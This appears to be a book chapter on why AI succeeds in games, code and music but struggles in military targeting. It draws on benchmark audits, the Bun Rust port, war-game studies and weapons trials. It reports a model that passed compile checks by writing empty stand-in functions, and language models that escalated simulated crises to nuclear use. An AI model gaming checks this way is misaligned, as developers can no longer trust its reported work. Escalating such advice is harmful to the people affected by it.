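A programmer can often write a test more easily than a solution. If a function should sort a list, a test can run it on [3, 1, 2] and check that the answer is [1, 2, 3]. Developers can have a model write thousands of programs and reward it for those that pass, much as provers learn from the proofs that Lean accepts. A test is weaker than a proof because it covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

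SWE-bench, a well-known measure of coding ability, takes its problems and tests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported fault or requested change that a programmer has already dealt with. The model receives the request and the old code, and must write a change that passes two sets of hidden tests, one for the new behaviour and one for everything that already worked.

In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected 500 problems that seemed fair and published them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

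In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the request. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. These are errors in the specification, like those in the verified software that Fonseca and colleagues examined, but here they made correct programs fail the tests.

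The flaws put a rough limit on honest scores. If 59.4% of 138 problems are flawed, that is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so 80.9% was already close to the limit.

Some models got past flawed tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the request did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the project's later history. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

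OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

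Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. But broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. On the higher count, 34.1% of the tasks are broken, so they could account for at most 34 points of the 57-point rise, and at least 23 points come from tasks that the reviewers did not reject. A little of that may come from memorised answers, since OpenAI also found leaked answers in this benchmark, though far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

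### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's coding ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length. The model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks that it completes 80% of the time.

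Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% figure is a lower limit because METR's set of tasks becomes unreliable beyond 16 hours.

METR fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the formula gives one half. With $h = 16$ hours, a chance of 80% at 3.1 hours requires $\beta \approx 0.84$. The same curve then reaches 99% only for tasks of about 4 minutes, or less if the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. That is a long way to extrapolate, so the 4 minutes is no more than a rough indication. But it shows how much the headline number depends on the reliability that a user needs.

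Automatic checking makes a 50% success rate much more useful. If attempts are independent and the tests catch every failure, five attempts at a 16-hour task have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. In practice, a model often fails the same task for the same reason each time, so the gain is smaller. Without a check, the user gets one result and has to guess whether it is correct.

### The Bun port

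Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run, but switching to it required rewriting 535,496 lines of Zig.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved all of Bun to Rust in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in that code. The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then kept working until all of Bun's tests passed on six kinds of computer.

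Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks that three engineers would have needed a year. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he has reasons to present the project well. He also says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already uses the Rust version. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found some support for this claim when he discovered an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of the tool.

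The port was unusually well suited to automatic checking. The old program defined the right behaviour, and its tests made more than a million checks on Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked unchanged on the new version, which Willison calls crucial. Most programming projects start without such a complete description of what the result should do.

Weak checks caused trouble even here. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the model replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. A sorting specification that accepts an empty list has the same kind of gap. Sumner changed the instructions for the writers and reviewers, and the stand-ins stopped appearing.

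After every test had passed, users and developers found 19 faults that the old version didn't have. In one case, the Zig code put a necessary step inside a check called `assert`, which always runs. The model translated it into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks similar but is removed, along with everything inside it, from the version users receive, so the feature broke for some users even though it worked for the developers. The team has fixed all 19 faults, and the new version also removes 128 older bugs, which is a good trade for most software.

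### More code, but not much more software

Passing tests is only part of producing software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

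| Measure | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects a developer works on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still review it, decide what to release and find users. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage with equal weights:

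$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

$X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ is finished software. The exponent −3 is $1 - 1/0.25$, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1, so does $Y$. Raising $X$ to 2.8, an increase of 180%, while $H$ stays at 1 raises $Y$ by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are invented, but they show how a very large gain in one stage can lead to a much smaller gain in finished software.

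The study measures the quality of the extra software only through ratings and downloads, and it leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. New apps may also need longer than three months to find an audience. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they start a busy project. However, the researchers matched them on earlier activity and found no such effect when they repeated the test with tools that don't use AI.

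The pattern fits what tests can and can't check. A computer can check within seconds whether a function returns the right number, but people have to judge whether a feature is worth releasing, so a model can't practise that judgment thousands of times an hour.

### Can listeners recognise generated music?

A music generator learns from a large collection of recordings and produces new ones from a written request. No program can reliably check whether a song is good, so people have to judge.

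Listeners often can't tell AI-generated songs from human ones. In the blind test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), they heard one of each and had to say which was which. When the songs were paired at random, listeners did no better than guessing. Random pairing makes the task hard, because most differences between a ballad and a dance track have nothing to do with who made them. The human songs also came from independent artists, so the test doesn't compare the generators with the most successful musicians.

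Listeners who try to tell AI music from human music may rely on stereotypes. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people were more likely to attribute electronic music to AI and associated ornaments and varied melodies with human composers. *Echoes of Humanity* mentions repetitive structure and artificial-sounding voices as clues to AI. Human musicians also make repetitive electronic music, so none of these clues is reliable.

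AI-generated music can be hard to recognise and still be worse than human music for some purposes. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) tested 152 people with upbeat and calm pieces. They tended to find the human pieces better at producing the intended emotion but to prefer the generated ones. Generated music could therefore be the better choice for background music in a shop but the worse one for a film scene that has to make people sad.

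### Music that is rare in the training data

Music generators do worse outside the styles that dominate their data. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared generated music from traditions around the world. The models did poorly on regional genres, and for some of these they produced something closer to pop or rock, without stopping or warning the user.

One reason is a lack of examples. *Missing Melodies* (2024) found that music datasets underrepresent several regions of the Global South, along with instruments such as the sitar and the tabla, which are central to Hindustani classical music. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) points out that recordings also often lack labels for their place of origin or their instruments. Without those labels, a model can't learn to connect a tradition's name with its sound.

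The format can exclude a tradition as well. MIDI, a common way to store music as a list of notes, gives each key of a piano a whole number $n$, with the frequency

$$f = 440 \times 2^{(n-69)/12} \text{ hertz}.$$

In MIDI, note number 69 is 440 hertz and number 70 is about 466. Some Arabic and Turkish music uses pitches between them, such as one near 453 hertz, which would need the number 69.5. Musicians can bend a MIDI note to reach it, but a system that learns only from the whole numbers will never encounter that pitch, no matter how many recordings in that format it learns from.

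Models that analyse music have a similar weakness. *CMI-Bench* (2025) tested how well these models identify instruments and genres. They did well on piano and Western pop, but much worse on bongos, harmonica, bossa nova and French chanson. They would therefore be poor at checking generated music, because they are least reliable where the generators most need checking.

### Why nobody may notice a wrong note

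A faulty program crashes or returns the wrong number, but a song has no correct version to compare it with. Suppose someone asks a music generator for a piece in a particular raga, a framework in Indian classical music that governs which notes a melody uses and how it moves between them, and gets a pleasant sitar tune that breaks those rules. A trained musician would hear the error within seconds, but a listener who doesn't know the raga would enjoy the tune and might get a false idea of how the raga sounds.

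This failure is easy to miss because most listeners aren't experts in the music they request, and the experts best able to notice it rarely hear the song. Average ratings won't reveal it either if few people request such music.

Because many answers are acceptable, users can also easily overlook ordinary failures. If 40% of generated songs are good enough and the results are independent, a user who makes four and keeps the best will end up with a good song 87% of the time, losing only a few seconds on each bad one.

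### Which properties does each success depend on?

AI's success in Go depends on an exact simulator and automatic scoring. Without them, a program would have to learn from records of human games, which are limited in number and contain human mistakes. Because the rules are stable, what the program learns in training remains useful. Success in Go depends least on tolerance for different answers. The ring attack works because misjudging one group is enough to lose a game that was going well.

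AI's success in code depends most on automatic checking. It also helps that errors made during development do little harm, as with Bun's 16,000 compiler errors, which harmed nobody. Once the software reaches users, errors do more harm and the tests no longer cover everything that can go wrong. This helps explain why people still review code before a release, and why their work limits how much new software appears.

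AI succeeded in music without automatic checking because training data is plentiful and almost unlimited variation is acceptable. Of the three successes, this one is the easiest to overstate, because a listener's approval shows only that the song is acceptable to that listener, whereas anyone can check the result of a Go game or whether code passes a test. In musical traditions with little data, generators lose the advantage of plentiful data, but the loss is mostly hidden because so much variation is acceptable.

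In games, code and music, mistakes made during practice do little harm, so developers can improve a system through millions of failures. The low stakes also allow a serious weakness to survive for years. KataGo was released in 2019 and many professionals used it for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness involving rings of stones before their attack in 2022.

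## Why are military tasks harder than games, code and music?

Combat lacks most of the properties that helped AI succeed in games, code and music. It has no exact simulator, and data from the conditions that matter are scarce. No program can reliably check whether a strike was right, many errors are irreversible, and the enemy changes the conditions on purpose. Only some military tasks have the remaining property, that many different answers are acceptable. A supply convoy may have several good routes, but the question of whether a vehicle is an ambulance has only one correct answer.

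Much of the public evidence concerns automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies military objects in data from cameras, radar and other sensors.

### Few pictures of the right things

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. At first, its data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Later data came from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him as saying the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

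These failures were silent, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would probably have caught few of them. But Simpson didn't say how many images the trial used, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from his account which change caused the failures.

Simpson blamed the training data. A driverless-car company can fix a similar problem by photographing more pedestrians and street lights, from more angles and in more weather conditions, but nobody can do that with Russian or Chinese missile launchers. An army may have plenty of satellite or drone images and almost none from any other viewpoint.

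In *Deep Learning*, a paper from the US research organisation the Institute for Defense Analyses, Richbourg (2018) describes defence as a field of "tiny data" because armed forces keep their equipment secret. He asks how many pictures of stealth aircraft existed before anyone used those aircraft. He suggests that neural networks may struggle where people can't supply labelled examples, just as expert systems struggled wherever people couldn't supply hand-written knowledge.

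Developers can fill some gaps in their training data with artificial images made from real ones. This can help with a missing camera angle, because the shape of a known launcher determines how it looks from above. But artificial images can't add facts the developers don't have. If the enemy has started welding metal cages onto its tanks, images generated from last year's photographs won't show the cages.

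Target recognition also gets worse in bad conditions, even with equipment that has been in use for years. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably changed since then. The published figures don't include the analysts' accuracy in the same bad conditions, so they don't show whether Maven loses more accuracy than people do.

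### A war has no exact simulator

The Go program KataGo could practise on millions of correctly scored games because its simulator was the game itself. A military simulator can calculate a missile's flight accurately, since physics doesn't change between training and use. But its designers have to guess where the enemy will hide, what the enemy will do after the first attack and when the enemy will give up. A program that practises in the simulator learns those guesses too. If simulated tanks never leave the road, the program can get a perfect score by searching only roads.

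War games with language models have the same problem. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each game, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which is unlikely to be used as an adviser.

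Those models are now old, but newer ones have escalated too. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have misjudged how it behaves under time pressure. Similarly, in the test of noisy digits, a network looked reliable until the noise increased by two more steps.

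There are good reasons to doubt that these games predict what would happen in a real crisis. The models may treat the exercise as fiction, and their training data include many stories in which a crisis ends in war. In a game, nobody dies if the models choose badly. A government would also be more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it command nuclear forces, and officials could reject the advice. The results also depend on the list of available actions, since a player can't choose a compromise that the designers left out.

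Comparing models with people helps separate the models' behaviour from the effects of the game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to teams of national security experts. The models and the experts agreed on a lot but differed significantly on particular actions. So a violent result doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more aggressive than a person would be in the same game, and a model's restraint in a simulation is weak evidence that it would be restrained in a real crisis.

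### No program can tell whether a strike was right

Some military tasks have answers that a computer can check. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, AI software chose weapons and aircraft for attacks on given targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software produced a plan in 10 seconds and a person took 16 minutes, so the software was 96 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the figure at about 400 times, perhaps because the software also produced more plans.

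Some of the plans wouldn't have worked, such as those that used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. A symbolic checker could catch this mistake with a rule that lists the weather each weapon works in, much as the validator VAL catches an impossible step in a Blocksworld plan. The general who described the experiment still expected people to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

It is much harder to write a rule that checks whether the target itself is right. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show a wall separated the two by 2016.

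Air Force Times reports that, according to CNN's sources, US commanders had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former military officials blamed people who had supplied old data to Maven and said AI was not the cause. The Pentagon had not given an official explanation when the article appeared, so software's role is uncertain.

If the sources are right, the error was a case of concept drift. The building was in the same place, but it was no longer a military site. An automatic check that compared the point of impact with the planned coordinates would have counted the strike as a success. A useful check would have needed newer information, some of which was easy to find because the school had its own website.

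Feedback after a strike is also incomplete. If a drone destroys a truck, a camera can confirm the explosion but may not show who was inside. If the software overlooks a target, there may be no record of the mistake. Developers who retrain a system on its confirmed hits would therefore learn little about the targets it overlooked, and some of the hits would be mislabeled.

### When almost everything in view is harmless

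Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Let $r$ be the share of vehicles that are targets, $d$ the share of targets that the software detects, and $f$ the share of harmless vehicles that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}.$$

Suppose the software scans 20,000 vehicles in an area where 1 in 200 is a target. That makes 100 targets and 19,900 harmless vehicles. With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the software correctly flags 95 vehicles and wrongly flags 199. Only 95 of the 294 flagged vehicles, or about 32%, are actual targets.

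If smoke or camouflage cuts the detection rate to 60% and raises the false alarm rate to 5%, the software finds 60 targets and flags 995 harmless vehicles, so under 6% of its alarms are right. The table also shows the results when each alarm must be confirmed by a second sensor that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Conditions | Sensors that must agree | Targets flagged (of 100) | Harmless vehicles flagged (of 19,900) | Alarms that are right |
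|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | One | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| Poor | One | 60 | 995 | 6% |
| Good | Two | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| Poor | Two | 36 | 50 | 42% |

A second sensor helps a lot in good conditions. But in poor conditions, more than half of the alarms are still false, and the software now misses almost two-thirds of the targets. The second sensor helps much less if the same smoke or decoy fools both.

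In an armoured column where half of the vehicles are targets, the same detector in good conditions would be right in 99% of its alarms. This is label shift, since targets are much more common in the column than on a road full of civilian traffic, but the vehicles look the same in both places. A test on a range full of tanks could therefore make the detector look far more trustworthy than it would be on the road.

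### Patriot in 2003

Written rules can fail in the same way. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, uses software to classify objects on its radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members, according to the Army Research Laboratory study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

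Patriot did its main job well in Iraq, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas these nine missiles appeared among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

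A very rare error can make up a large share of engagements when real targets are also rare. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%, but US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, so the two mistakes made up 18% of them. Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate, and the number of flights is only a rough measure of exposure, since some aircraft passed many Patriot units and others passed none. The Defense Science Board estimates that there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot unit and a friendly aircraft.

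One fault was in Patriot's rules. A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. A friendly aircraft returning home could meet these criteria. The program had no representation of a missile beyond them, just as MYCIN had no representation of what a patient was.

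Other safeguards failed too. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, and the Defense Science Board found that this system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot units also got little information from other radars. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so they can't be explained by the classification rules alone.

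People were supposed to catch such errors. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the operators' training hadn't included this. The Army had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system without question. An operator who doubts the software has very little time to decide and can't undo a mistake. Firing may kill the pilot of a friendly aircraft, while waiting may let an anti-radiation missile kill the crew.

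The Defense Science Board recommended more human control over Patriot's main actions and better identification equipment. Friendly fire still happens, and in March 2026 it brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait, though their crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treats the incident as a warning about automation, but reports that early accounts disagreed about whether a Patriot unit or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Until investigators settle that question, the incident provides little evidence about software.

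### An enemy who studies the system

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once tested a robot that was supposed to detect people approaching it. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

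Paul Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official and tells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). In Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, he adds that the test doesn't show what AI could do by 2023. The training data were also very narrow, so the detector could recognize little beyond people walking. The more lasting lesson is that the Marines needed only a day to find several inputs outside the detector's domain, without access to the network's weights.

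In Ukraine, both sides constantly try to fool target-recognition software. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials, manufacturers and others in the industry. It found that target recognition works well in controlled settings but gets worse on the battlefield, where it encounters inflatable tanks, camouflage, jamming, fog and crowded streets. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their models frequently on new battlefield data. They prefer small models that learn from small datasets, partly because these are quicker to update.

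In a 2026 LB.ua interview, *Куди рухаються системи штучного інтелекту й чи можна їх зупинити* ("Where are AI systems heading, and can anyone stop them?"), an interviewee who seems to work in Ukraine's drone industry says that dummy targets can help against AI guidance in some situations but are no cure-all, because developers can quickly retrain a model and the enemy scouts an area before attacking. The interviewee also claims that good detection software recognises objects much better than people do, and that nine dummies around one real vehicle would cause trouble for a human operator too.

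That last point is fair, since decoys are much older than AI. But the claim about software comes without test results, and others in the industry are less confident. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are still camouflaged. The two statements may describe different conditions, since software could be better than people at identifying a vehicle in plain view and still miss one under a net.

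Retraining helps only after someone has noticed the failure, collected examples and sent out the new version. Until then, every copy of the software makes the same mistake. An enemy who can change a decoy in a day has an advantage over developers who need a week to respond. The results from Go also suggest that retraining protects against particular tricks more easily than it fixes the underlying weakness.

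DARPA has run two programmes on hostile inputs. The first, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), set out to develop defences that work against many kinds of attack. Earlier defences covered only specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). By March 2024, DARPA had passed new defensive tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Having these tools doesn't establish how well any particular weapon resists deception.

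The newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), tries to find that out. Most published attacks took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the network, so they may not work as well in the field. DARPA writes that, as a result, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". They could be larger or smaller than laboratory results suggest. In tests on commercial cars, most published attacks on traffic sign recognition did not work.

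SABER is building a team of specialists who will attack the military's own AI systems to find weaknesses. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the plan includes four exercises over nine months, with tests on unmanned ground vehicles. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, March 2026) still described the assessments as future work that will cover ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

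### Why can a taxi drive itself?

Driverless taxis seem to contradict this pessimism. They operate in public among unpredictable people, and their mistakes can kill, but their record is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's newer figure for pedestrian crashes, 13 times safer over 170 million miles, is also a 92% reduction.

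These are the company's own analyses, and they can't yet show much about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about two deaths in 170 million miles. The advantage in injuries, though, is far too large to be chance, so driving must have something that combat lacks.

| Property | Driverless taxis | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or data | Millions of miles on the same streets, and recorded drives that engineers can replay | Little data on new enemy equipment, and guesses about enemy behaviour |
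| Automatic checking | Good for crashes, weaker for near misses | Good for whether a weapon hit a point, poor for whether it should have |
| Cheap errors | No, but the car can often slow down or stop | No, and waiting can also cost lives |
| Stable rules | Mostly, and other road users want to avoid a crash | No, because the enemy wants the system to fail |
| Many acceptable answers | Usually, since a car can wait or take another route | For routes and plans, but rarely for identifying a target |

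Mistakes can kill in driving as well as in combat, yet driverless cars exist, so high stakes alone don't rule out automation. Driving differs from combat mainly in the data, the checks and the behaviour of other people. Pedestrians may step out without looking, but they almost never study a car's software to cause a crash. Most drivers brake to avoid a driverless car that makes a mistake, while an enemy would exploit the mistake.

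A taxi company can also choose where and when its cars drive. Waymo began with a few cities, tested its cars with people at the wheel and now shuts down service before a storm. An army can postpone some of its own attacks, but the enemy may still attack in bad weather. Even with these advantages, Waymo's cars drove into flood water and construction zones, which suggests that a military system would meet many unfamiliar situations in a war.

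### Tasks that resemble games and tasks that need judgment

Some military tasks have several of the five properties. When a missile defence system steers an interceptor, physics limits how the incoming missile can move, a simulator can produce many realistic flights, and sensors can usually detect whether the interceptor hit. Terminal guidance, which steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen, is also fairly narrow because the software has to track one object in its camera image. CSIS's interviewees report much higher strike success with terminal guidance than without it. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives in which the targets aren't camouflaged.

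A narrow task, such as hitting a target, can depend on a much harder one, such as choosing the right target. Patriot was good at hitting its targets, but two of them were friendly aircraft. Similarly, if a person selects the wrong truck, better terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit that truck.

The hardest tasks need legal judgment about civilians. Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A developer can't turn these duties into a set of labelled photographs. A man with a rifle might be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter who is trying to surrender. Whether an attack on him is lawful may depend on what happened a minute earlier, or on whether the building behind him has become a shelter.

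Weighing a strike's expected civilian harm against its military advantage has no set of correct answers to check against. Two experienced military lawyers may disagree about the same strike, and they have to estimate both the harm and the advantage before anyone knows the result. An AI system could learn to imitate one lawyer's past decisions, but matching those decisions wouldn't show that a new one was lawful.

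A simple specification can leave out civilians. Asked about Russian drones that hit civilians, LB.ua's interviewee says the software has simply learned to hit any moving object. If that is true, a strike on a moving civilian car is within the system's domain, and the software is doing what its developers trained it to do. Training it on more data about moving objects would make it more accurate but wouldn't help it spare civilians.

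The Ukrainian companies that spoke to Air Force Times say a human operator makes the final decision to strike. The operator may notice a school bus or a white flag if the picture is clear and there is time to look. This check helps less when the operator relies on the same outdated map as the software.

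## How have autonomous combat systems performed in tests and in war?

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. CSIS describes it as the first fully uncrewed operation of the war and reports that it destroyed the positions. But people steered the machines remotely, so the attack provides very little evidence about how AI performs in combat.

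Reports on "autonomous" weapons often mix up four tasks that software can take over from a person.

| Task | What the software decides | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Where the vehicle is and how to move | The destination and the target |
| Terminal guidance | How to steer over the last stretch | The target |
| Target recognition | Which objects in view look like targets | Whether to attack any of them |
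| Target selection | Which object to attack | The area, the kinds of target and when to start |

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, has to do the last of these.

### AI pilots

Dogfighting is an especially hard kind of navigation because the right path depends on an opponent who is trying to spoil it. In August 2020, DARPA ran AlphaDogfight, a contest held in a flight simulator. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

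The contest was more like Go than war. The simulator gave the program the exact position of both aircraft, while a real pilot relies on eyesight and imperfect sensors. The program also won largely by flying straight at its opponent and firing at close range. US training rules forbid this because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in a simulator does no real damage.

DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time but never had to during the dogfights, which is good evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force did not publish who won, so the flights are weak evidence of how well AI fights.

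The US Air Force now wants uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes from the US weapons makers General Atomics and Anduril first flew in August and October 2025. The US Navy has run demonstrations with the BQM-177A, a jet drone that normally imitates an enemy missile in target practice. The organisations that run such demonstrations also want to buy or sell the aircraft. The Air Force plans to leave the decision to fire with a person, so we would learn little about target selection even from a perfect flight.

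### Finding the way without a signal

Most drones depend on radio signals from navigation satellites and from an operator. An enemy can jam both by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide. Some find their position by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data.

One of these drones, the Lyutyi, reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. That figure could lead readers to overestimate what its software does. An operator told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission that describes the target and the flight minute by minute. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, but a person usually flies the final approach.

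Shield AI, a US company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine in 2024. On a test range, the drone kept working while seven powerful jammers were running. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it located an air-defence missile battery that they hit with rockets. These results come from the manufacturer, whose engineers supported the flight. But Ukraine then ordered more than 200 drones from the company, which suggests that its forces had seen the V-BAT work.

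Another trial, held in Alaska in June 2025, went worse. Over four days, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested whether long-range attack drones from two US companies, AV and Dragoon, could find and hit targets despite jamming. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025), written by a reporter who watched the tests, describes one day on which AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target and then crashed into a hill. Dragoon's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. By the end of the trial, both drones were landing closer to their targets.

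Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to explain the failures because jamming and software bugs can interact. A drone that misses under jamming may have lost track of its position, misread its camera image or hit an ordinary programming error, and the crash looks the same in each case.

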